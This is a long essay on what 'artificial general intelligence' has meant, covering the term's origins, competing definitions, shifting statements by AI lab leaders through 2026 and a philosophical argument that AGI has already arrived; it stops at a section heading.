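# Artificial general intelligence as a goal for AI labs: what the term has meant and whether it is still useful

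## Where the term AGI came from and what it has been taken to mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a name for AI with broad ability, at about the human level or above. Narrow AI, by contrast, handles one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Most people who use the term AGI would accept this distinction, but they disagree about which abilities a system needs, and how much of each, before it counts. The disagreement matters because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models) have made AGI their goal. When OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, 2026, it said that AGI might have arrived or be close. In response, Musser (2026) asked in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* what the term still means, since its meaning has shifted as it moved from technical papers to Silicon Valley.

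### A new name for an old ambition

The ambition behind AGI is about as old as the electronic computer. Sun's history of the word, *agi (disambiguation)*, starts with Alan Turing, who in 1947 imagined machines that could do any job of a "human computer" (a person who calculated for a living) ten thousand times faster. In 1955 John McCarthy launched the Dartmouth summer project on simulating human intelligence. The progress that followed was mostly on single tasks, and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives chess, medical diagnosis and driving as examples. By the 1990s, researchers who still wanted a machine that could think about anything were a fringe. Ben Goertzel, one of them, told Musser that "people thought you were a nutcase" if you brought it up.

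The earliest known use of the phrase comes from outside that group, in a paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) argued that self-replicating factories would make an arms race unstable, because a country that started one replication cycle late would have about half its rival's weapons. Gubrud thought advanced AI could have the same effect, since an automated war industry would not tire or refuse orders. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can stand in for a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", such as running a mine or planning a battle. These systems did not have to be conscious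 or resemble a brain.

Few people in AI noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI. Its working title was "Real AI", Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. He also used that name privately for the subject, he says in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with MIRI, a research institute in the same circle. He thought it too controversial for a cover and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. He heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

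*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001 and the book to 2007, while Goertzel remembers 2002 "or so" and 2005. The paper also quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes the definition sound much less military than it was.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already writing about "strong AI", but Goertzel had two objections to that term. The opposite of strong is weak, an insulting word for a program like Deep Blue, which played chess very well. Philosophers also already used the term for a different idea, which they associate with John Searle, that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the common ability that psychologists infer from IQ tests. Goertzel acknowledged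 its drawbacks, writing that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a clear idea what intelligence is. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had by then collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence.

The book did not settle the term's meaning either. One passage, which Burnell and colleagues quote, defines AGI as systems with some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems and learn to solve ones they did not know about when they were created. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, notes that on the opening page Pennachin and Goertzel describe a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". Gubrud, by contrast, had set consciousness aside as irrelevant. So the term had at least two quite different meanings before any company adopted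 it. This did little harm in the early 2000s, because AGI meant AI that was not narrow, and all AI at the time was narrow.

### Four families of definition

Definitions have multiplied since. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) offers a useful way to sort them, by what each one counts as an achievement rather than by its wording. Two definitions can both contain the phrase "human-level" and still measure different things. Sorted this way, most definitions in public use fall into four families, which concern economic work, the range of human thought, the learning of new skills, and human-like conversation.

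The best-known definition of AGI is an economic one. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of the company's principles and commitments, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" describes what people in the field now call an agent, an AI system that takes many steps toward a goal with little human input. A program that receives a bug report, finds the fault, writes a repair and tests it is more of an agent than a chatbot that answers one question at a time. "Outperform" means that matching humans is not enough. "Most" is imprecise, because the Charter gives neither a percentage nor a list of jobs, and it leaves open whether plumbing and nursing count.

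The idea had a forerunner in the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's "employment test", described by Sun, which would have measured progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. This is a lower standard than OpenAI's, which requires machines to do the work better than people. An advantage of both standards is that they can be applied to work without settling what intelligence is. But law, cost or habit may keep employers from using a system for years after it becomes capable of a job, and the Charter's definition doesn't specify whether capability or actual use counts. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

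Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, takes the human mind as the standard. In an interview with Kantrowitz at Davos in early 2026 (*Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*), he said that AGI must show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". The system would have to come up with a mathematical conjecture worth solving, not just solve a hard one. It would also have to be able to produce a theory like general relativity, found a new style of art as Picasso did, and have the physical intelligence of an athlete. When Kantrowitz objected that such a machine sounds superhuman, Hassabis replied that individual people have done these things, so the human brain is evidently capable of them. His standard is the best that human brains have achieved across all these fields, which no single person has ever met.

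Hassabis's colleagues set a much lower bar. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper with Legg as an author, defines AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. Many possible machines could meet that definition without handling all cognitive tasks or matching Einstein. Bennett (2025) objects to human-level definitions in general because, although intuitive, they put our own species at the centre and are hard to quantify.

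François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than by a list of its abilities, however long. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for "priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what the designers built in, experience is the practice the system has had, and generalization difficulty is roughly how far new situations differ from familiar ones. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at an unfamiliar game, one after a hundred matches and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. Chollet's reason is that, with unlimited data or enough built-in knowledge, engineers can get high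 performance at any given task from a system that would fail at the next one. Chollet therefore describes AGI, in wording that Toner quotes, as "a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data".

Bennett traces this approach to Legg and Hutter, who had defined intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and had put it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

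Here π is the system under test, and μ ranges over every environment a computer could simulate. V is the system's expected reward in each environment. K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count more toward the total than complicated ones. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding K. Genewein and colleagues use it as a conceptual guide, treating intelligence as a continuum on which "human level" is a region with no natural boundary.

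In practice, researchers measure and compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Chollet built a series of them, the ARC-AGI tests, from visual puzzles that are easy for people but hard for computers. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping benchmark questions private, because a system that has already seen the answers is tested only on recall. They also recommend giving human volunteers the same instructions and tools as the machine. Several groups have built scoring frameworks for AGI on such tests.

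The fourth family is older than the term "AGI". In 1950 Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing was not defining AGI, and Aguilera Briones reads the game as a way to avoid a definition by replacing "can machines think?", which had no clear answer, with a question that an experiment could answer. Many people still consider a machine that can pass for human in conversation to be AGI. But the game tests how closely a machine resembles a person, which is different from how capable it is. A machine that multiplied two ten-digit numbers instantly would be easy to identify, so its designers would have to make it answer more slowly.

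These families of definitions overlap. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that learning is almost a defining feature of AGI and that "general" means general learning, which brings him close to Chollet. The 2007 book definition also included learning to solve new problems. Still, the definitions differ in what one would check: payrolls and work output under the Charter, the human faculty at which the system is weakest under Hassabis's definition, how much practice the system needs under Chollet's, and a judge's guesses in Turing's game.

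### Breadth, level and jagged capability

Part of the confusion comes from conflating generality, which is how many kinds of task a system can handle, with performance, which is how well it does them. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is narrow but strong because it is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Musser contrasts it with the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. People could give these models almost any request, but they could barely hold a conversation, so they were general but weak. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are much more impressive than a calculator but are also narrow and strong.

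The word "general" in AGI refers only to breadth. Goertzel published a formal definition that separated the generality of an intelligence from its degree. Human level was a reference point on the performance scale, and he told Musser it was "an arbitrary point". In everyday use, people have since come to conflate breadth with performance, and many take "AGI" to mean a machine that surpasses everyone at everything.

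AI far more capable than humans in most or all respects is called superintelligence. The philosopher Bostrom (1997), writing in the same year as Gubrud, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring it to reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology.

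The differences between these definitions matter largely because AI has improved unevenly. Real systems have jagged capabilities, meaning they are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. Sun points out that AI discovered wholly new proteins before it could count the r's in "strawberry". Toner asks readers to imagine even progress, from mouse to chimp to human or from preschooler to PhD. A machine on that path would reach the human level at nearly everything at about the same time, and it would meet the definitions of OpenAI, Hassabis and Chollet soon after one another.

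Because AI progress is jagged, different definitions of AGI could be met years apart. If, for example, AI reached the human level in one of ten abilities every two years, a definition requiring most of them would be met with the sixth ability, and a definition requiring all of them would be met with the tenth, eight years later. If AI reached all ten within a single year, the gap would be a few months. By the time AI reaches the human level in the last ability, it will be far beyond that level in the early ones, which is why Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. Chollet's definition may be met at yet another time, since a system could, after enormous amounts of training, do most paid work well and still be slow to learn anything new.

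Toner counts serious people who declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others, often looking at the same systems, said it was still a decade or more away. For Goertzel and his friends in 2002, AGI was a direction for research, away from chess programs and spam filters, so they didn't need a test for when it had been achieved. Companies that set out to build AGI do need one, as do contracts and laws that depend on its arrival.

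## How the leaders of AI labs have talked about AGI, 2015 to 2026

Most people have heard about AGI from the heads of a few companies, in blog posts, podcasts and press briefings, and these leaders have not described it consistently. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has at various times called AGI his company's mission, a sloppy term, very close, already behind us, and irrelevant. He was complaining about the word while still promising AGI, and some of his rivals hardly changed their language, so the inconsistency is not simply a result of believers losing enthusiasm for a hyped word.

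### OpenAI before GPT-5

OpenAI's founding announcement in December 2015 used the terms "digital intelligence" and "human-level AI". Histories of the company usually say that its founders set out to build AGI, as Goldman does in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (2025), and that was roughly their ambition. By the time of its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had made AGI its official term. The term also became part of the office culture. According to Goldman, the head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas", and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, led researchers in campfire chants of "Feel the AGI!"

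*Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023), posted on February 24, 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, brought the term AGI to a much larger audience. It described AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans" and said that it could bring abundance, a faster-growing world economy and new scientific knowledge. Critics objected at once. Futurism quoted Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematics professor at Bentley University, who called AGI "a sci-fi marketing ploy" and not a scientific concept.

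At the Technical University of Munich, after the release of GPT-4, Altman said that "a lot of people" would have considered systems like it AGI ten years earlier, but that people now saw a nice little chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI* connects this to the "AI effect", the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. By the time of o1, a late-2024 model that works through problems in steps before answering, Altman was calling AGI a "less useful term", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AGI is becoming a "less useful term"*. Yet Goldman reports that in late 2024 he also told a Y Combinator video podcast that AGI might arrive in 2025.

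In a Bloomberg interview published on January 5, 2025, which PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* excerpts, Altman said that AGI had "become a very sloppy term". He preferred OpenAI's five levels, which run from chatbots to systems able to do the work of a whole organisation, because "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". Then, within about a day, he wrote in "Reflections", a post on his personal blog, that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". TIME reported that, according to the same post, OpenAI was starting to turn its attention to superintelligence. The qualification "as we have traditionally understood it" let Altman treat AGI as an engineering job that the company knew how to finish, and place its real ambition beyond AGI.

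Some fans then took teasers from OpenAI employees as hints that the company had already built AGI, and Altman told them to lower their expectations "100x", according to Fortune (2025). But he kept using the term, and on February 9 he published an essay about how everyone on Earth could share in the benefits of AGI, perhaps through a personal "compute budget" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI*, 2025). Around the same time he said that AGI was "coming into view". Barfield's *Startups and academics clash* (2025) contrasted that phrase with the opinion of many researchers that such claims were marketing spin.

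### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025. When CNBC's *Squawk Box* asked Altman about AGI that week, he said, "I think it's not a super useful term" (Newsio 2025, republishing CNBC). GPT-5 had disappointed people who expected a leap, and Goldman counts its reception among the biggest reasons the term fell out of favour that summer.

In December 2025 Altman tried another way to dispose of the word. On the Big Technology Podcast he proposed that everyone agree "AGI kinda went whooshing by", added "okay, fine, we built AGIs", and suggested moving on to superintelligence. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* gives his proposed definition of superintelligence: a system that would do better as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large lab than any person could, even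 a person assisted by AI. He thought a definition was needed because, with AGI, "we never defined that". The remark is odd, since OpenAI's Charter had contained a definition for seven years, but it is fair if he meant that the Charter included no test. In 2024 he had already predicted that AGI would arrive within five years and have surprisingly little effect on society.

By the summer of 2026 Altman was again talking about AGI as a future event. 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* gives a Chinese transcript of Altman's July 28 appearance on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*. He said he found it hard to name things that GPT-5.6, OpenAI's model at the time, could not do. But he did not consider it real AGI, because it could not keep learning as it worked or carry out complicated physical tasks by itself. He still thought AGI was very close, and that in 2019 he and his colleagues would have taken the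 current models for AGI. The inability to keep learning is a large gap by the definitions of Chollet and Hassabis, who both put learning near the centre of general intelligence. It is also hard to reconcile with Altman's remark seven months earlier that "we built AGIs".

*奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026) summarises another interview, released two days earlier, in which Altman said that humanity was already in the singularity, a name for runaway technological change. He described it as a long exponential curve with no single moment of take-off. *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (新智元, 2026) reports that a month later, in an interview released on August 26, he expected AGI by the end of 2026.

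Then, around September 1, he complained on a podcast that AGI was "very poorly defined" and dismissed it as "an irrelevant marketing term". The quotation is second-hand, from *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post that draws on a report in The Guardian.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, briefed reporters on September 3 for the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes The New Stack's account of the briefing. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and suggested that future observers might pick Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. A reporter wanted to know if this was an official announcement of AGI. Brockman replied that no contract depended on the word any more (the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had ended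 in April) and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", which most outlets quoted. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, adds that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

Brockman had been no more exact earlier. Thompson (2026) recorded *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* before the launch and published it the day after. In the Chinese translation by 卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个"在10万块GPU上训练的模型"，跨越了"应用门槛"*, Brockman says that perhaps the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, and that in a sense the AGI era had already begun.

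Little of this hedging reached the headlines. One example is Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) sets the claim beside the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter. The comparison makes the claim sound like a finding that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, though Brockman's reported remarks were much less precise.

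Hermes emphasizes the contrast between the announcement by Brockman, the president, and the dismissal of the term AGI by Altman, the chief executive, two days earlier. But the two disagreed less than it seems, since neither thought that AGI had a clear boundary. Altman took this as a reason to dismiss the term, while Brockman used the vagueness to announce an era without having to show that a threshold had been crossed. Siegler notes that Altman, like Brockman, was already presenting the launch as a moment that people would later look back on as the arrival of AGI.

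### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has been much more consistent about the term AGI than Altman. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, he wrote that he disliked the term because he found it imprecise and too tied to science fiction and hype. He used "powerful AI" instead, for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About 'AGI'?* quotes him as having "always disliked" the term AGI. He objects only to the name, since the system he describes is more capable than many definitions of AGI require. Goldman reports that he thought it could arrive by 2027.

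Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, went a little further in January 2026 and called the term AGI "outdated". She told CNBC that AI had already passed human ability by some definitions, for instance in writing code, but still fell short at many other things people do. Her argument is based on AI's uneven abilities, so unlike her brother's it depends on how far AI has come. Even so, Goldman found that executives at Anthropic and DeepMind still called themselves "AGI-pilled", slang that to some of them means AGI is imminent and to others only that models will keep getting better.

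The two Google DeepMind founders who did most to promote the term AGI still use it. Shane Legg, who suggested it to Goertzel, was still co-authoring papers on how to define and measure AGI in 2026. He also still gives an even chance of human-level AGI by about 2028, a forecast he first published more than a decade ago. Demis Hassabis told reporters in 2025 that the world was "on the cusp" of AGI. At Davos in January 2026, a month after Altman described AGI as "whooshing by", Hassabis said that AGI should not become a marketing term. He repeated that a system must have all the cognitive abilities humans have to count as AGI, a standard that no system had yet met.

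Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", by which he meant language models. He had said much the same in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig of Stanford. So two senior people at Google have held fixed and opposite positions for years, and they disagree over how to define AGI.

### Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia

Mark Zuckerberg adopted AGI as a goal late and soon replaced it with superintelligence. In January 2024 he said that Meta's next generation of services required "building full general intelligence". In a public letter of July 30, 2025, he wrote that "developing superintelligence is now in sight". By then he had already reorganised Meta's AI work into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. He promised a "personal superintelligence" that would help each user pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with rivals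 who wanted to automate all valuable work. He did not announce that Meta or anyone else had achieved general intelligence in the meantime.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has been the most openly sceptical of the group. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was "benchmark hacking" for a company to declare its own AGI milestone, and that he would look for much faster growth of the world economy instead. He also said, as quoted by Gizmodo, that he did not expect anyone to reach "AGI as defined, at least by us in our contract" soon. According to leaked documents, that definition required a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Nadella could therefore believe AI was improving very fast and still doubt that any system would soon meet the definition.

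By 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg and now runs Microsoft AI, had proposed his own alternative to AGI, "artificial capable intelligence", meaning systems that can carry out complicated goals in the real world. He suggested testing such a system by asking it to turn $100,000 into $1 million. In October 2025, a new agreement with OpenAI left Microsoft free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. When Suleyman announced his team's plans under that agreement, he called the goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that people keep in their service. He also said that Microsoft would stop the work if it threatened humanity, Windows Central reports.

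Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, treats whether AI has reached AGI as a matter of which test is used. In March 2024 he told an audience at Stanford that if AGI meant passing every test people could set, AI would reach it within five years. On Nvidia's earnings call of August 26, 2026, he said that for many tasks one could say that AGI had been achieved. According to a Chinese-language report by 新智元, an analyst had asked what he thought of OpenAI and others pursuing AGI so hard. Huang thought there was little to argue about, because the industry had not agreed on what intelligence is, let alone on how to measure AGI. He preferred to talk about agents, and predicted that Nvidia might soon have about 40,000 human employees and 400,000 or even 4 million digital ones.

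### Why the framings changed

Outsiders cannot observe why an executive chooses a word, so every explanation of these shifts involves guessing at motives. Readers can use the dates to check some of these explanations. If an event caused a change in language, the change should have come after it, and people unaffected by the event should not have changed their language in the same way at the same time.

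Altman says the vagueness of "AGI" matters now because AI has become good enough. By January 2025 he could point to five levels of system, each of which somebody would call AGI, and Daniela Amodei made a similar point a year later. The timing fits his explanation reasonably well, since he first complained about the word's usefulness around the time of o1, not in 2018 or 2023. Musser observes that the AI field used to redraw the boundary between human and machine after each advance to keep the two apart, and that frontier labs have lately been trying to erase it. Executives have more reason to care how AGI is defined if they think their products are close to it.

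Some commentators give the opposite explanation for the same remarks. Goldman links the cooler talk of AGI in August 2025 to GPT-5's reception and to fears that progress was slower than insiders had claimed. Gizmodo went further, arguing that companies were backing away from AGI because large language models could not reach it. That is hard to reconcile with later statements by OpenAI's leaders, who called AGI very close in July 2026 and announced its era in September. Goldman's more modest explanation, that a disappointing launch made talk of AGI embarrassing for a few months, is harder to dismiss.

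The companies also had contractual motives for how they talked about AGI. While the AGI clause was in force, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would have restricted Microsoft's access to later technology. This gave Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, a reason to want a high threshold. Nadella's scepticism suited that interest, although he may well have been sincere. OpenAI had a reason to stay free to declare AGI later. Goldman cites a Wired report that people inside OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on how to measure AI progress might make such a declaration harder. Brockman's answer at the Astra briefing is the most direct evidence that the contract mattered, because he brought it up himself when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. The clause was gone by then, so he could say "AGI era" without raising a contractual issue.

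But the clause cannot explain Altman's changes of tone. He said "we built AGIs" in December 2025, when the clause still existed, and dismissed the word most harshly about five months after the clause ended. It also can't explain why the mood changed so widely in the summer of 2025, including among people who weren't parties to the contract. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in April of that year that AGI would come within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, both called AGI "overhyped".

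Money and regulation may have mattered more than the contract did. Merchant (2024), in *AI Generated Business*, argues that OpenAI began without a discernible business model, and that AGI helped it to attract investment, sell to large companies, market itself and recruit. That explains well why the company used the word so much in its early years, but it is less clear what the same motive predicts for a company with large revenues. Shay Boloor, a market strategist whom Goldman interviewed, thought that investors now reward execution over talk of "someday superintelligence", which would favour dropping the word. 新智元 argues the reverse, that Altman needed to invoke AGI before OpenAI's stock market listing, planned for 2027, because a more valuable and profitable rival would probably list first. Companies do face both pressures, but a financial motive is a weak explanation if it can account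 for both using the word and dropping it. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, suspects that Altman called AGI "not a useful term" to avoid regulation. He told Goldman that it was "smarter for them to just talk about AGI in private with their investors". He offered no evidence of such private talk, and Brockman's public announcement a year later doesn't fit the theory well.

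The remaining possible explanation is criticism. People have called AGI hype for as long as OpenAI has been famous, from Giansiracusa in 2023 to Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, who described talk of AGI as "hypnosis" and said he was "extremely suspect" of anyone who promoted it. Criticism alone explains the timing poorly, because Altman kept using the word for more than two years after the first round of criticism. It may explain his choice of words, since by September 2026 he was calling AGI a "marketing term", as his critics had when he wrote *Planning for AGI and beyond*. If he wanted to escape the charge of hype, his company undid the effect within days. Siegler responded to the launch by saying that Brockman had in effect admitted AGI was a marketing term and then used it for marketing. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) included responses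 from Australian specialists.

Some AI leaders have kept the same position on AGI. Hassabis and Legg watched the same advances and heard the same criticism as Altman, but kept using the term. They had a fixed idea of what it meant and no publicly known contract that depended on it. Dario Amodei rejected the term before the disappointment over GPT-5, and Agüera y Arcas has thought since 2023 that AGI is here. Unlike these four, Altman never settled on one threshold. At different times he used OpenAI's Charter, the five levels, what people in 2019 would have thought, and a list of remaining gaps. Depending on the standard, AGI could be in the past, here now, or a few months away. Much of what looks like a change of mind about AI may therefore be a change in the standard he was using, influenced by commercial and legal pressures.

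## The case that AGI has already arrived

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang both spoke in 2026 as if AGI had arrived, but neither gave much of an argument for it. The fullest argument comes from the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. The four spent a year discussing the question at the University of California San Diego. Their February commentary in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), concludes that large language models already have general intelligence. If they are right, AGI arrived at least half a year before GPT-6 Astra.

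### From human behaviour to machine behaviour

The authors start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They assume that humans have it, and set aside the view that nothing does. On their account, humans have abilities in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and perform strongly within each. They don't say exactly how much breadth or depth is enough. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes them as saying that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary". They rely instead on clear cases, such as a person, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't.

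If individual people are the standard, several popular requirements for AGI no longer apply. AGI can't require perfection or mastery of every field, because every person makes mistakes and is ignorant of most fields. It also needn't work like a brain or surpass people. Johnson, writing for the authors' university, adds that they reject commercial standards such as profitability, because profit is a possible result of intelligence, not part of it. Matching an individual person is a far lower bar than that of Hassabis, who wants a system to match the best that human brains have ever done.

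We judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence adds up. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) credits the philosopher Gilbert Harman with popularising the idea in 1965. Suppose a new colleague answers a question about tax, repairs a spreadsheet and explains a joke. The colleague might have memorised how to do all three, but general intelligence is a better explanation, and it also predicts that the next unfamiliar request will go well. Chen and colleagues argue that the same behaviour should count equally when it comes from a machine, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language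 models have already given us.

They sort that evidence into three levels. The lowest, which they name after the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. They think models have reached the expert level, and they don't require the superhuman level because hardly any human reaches it. Their evidence for the expert level, according to Mindplex's *Turing’s Ghost in the Machine* (2026), includes gold-medal scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, proofs of new theorems and solutions to doctoral-level physics problems.

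The main evidence for the lowest level is an experiment by two other researchers at San Diego, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not the Bergen who co-wrote the Nature article). For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they recruited 284 students and online workers to play Turing's imitation game in rounds of up to five minutes. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human over the real person in 185 of 254 games, or 73%. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23%, so they weren't just guessing.

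However, the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. Without that persona, its score fell to 36%. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a model had to appear ignorant of some things to pass. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. The result does seem to extend beyond English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model also passed in Finnish, where the researchers had expected judges to do better, although it notes that other versions of the test have produced different results. Passing is still fairly weak evidence of general intelligence,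 and the case that AGI has arrived depends mostly on evidence at the expert level.

### The objections Chen and colleagues answer

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, some better than others. Their best answer is to the charge that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which recombines patterns from its training text and so must fail at anything really new. Models have falsified that prediction by solving unpublished mathematical problems.

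Some critics then argue that models can only interpolate (fill gaps between known examples) and cannot extrapolate (go beyond them). In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, one contributor answered that this distinction is hard to apply outside toy examples, because a model's inputs vary in so many dimensions that nearly every new one counts as extrapolation. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, said more specifically that judges sometimes decide cases for political or policy reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model that has read only the opinions reasons like a law student. This is a real limit, but as another contributor said, it looks like ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence, since a brilliant student with the same reading list would have the same problem.

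The authors give a weaker answer to the objection that models have no body. They say that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it only ever spoke to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. These examples show that a thinker doesn't have to move. But Hawking did have a body, as Will Conner pointed out in the comments at Daily Nous, and the more serious objection is that an intelligent system may have to act on its surroundings and adjust to what happens. Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed a tension with the authors' definition. They define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, some of which involve controlling a body, and then call it an anthropocentric bias to expect those tasks of a machine. The words "almost all" in their definition allow exceptions, but physical tasks are a large part of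 what people do for a living.

Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't form goals of their own, and that even coding agents usually start work only when a user gives them a task. They argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. A contributor to Leiter Reports replied that *general* intelligence does require autonomy, because in a truly new situation nobody has specified the task and the system has to work out what is worth doing. The Oracle comparison is a good answer if general intelligence means being able to do tasks, as Chen and colleagues say it does. But a system like the Oracle would not meet the definitions in OpenAI's Charter and the 2007 book, which both require autonomy.

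The choice of definition matters even more for learning. A child can pick up a concept from a few examples, whereas a language model needs an enormous amount of text. Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery is as good a player as one who took a single year. The two players are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, so the example supports his argument at least as much as Chen's. Joscha Bach, an AGI pioneer whom Musser interviewed, similarly thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn and reason better despite having read far less.

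A related complaint is that models have no lasting memory. They can consult saved notes, but they don't go on learning from their work as an employee does, which is one reason Altman declined to call GPT-5.6 AGI. David Duffy, commenting at Daily Nous, compared this to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that prevents people from forming new memories, and said that a person with such a deficit can still be generally intelligent. The comparison works if AGI is defined by what a system can do right now, but much less well if the definition is economic, since someone who could form no new memories would struggle in most jobs.

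### The earlier argument that generality came with language

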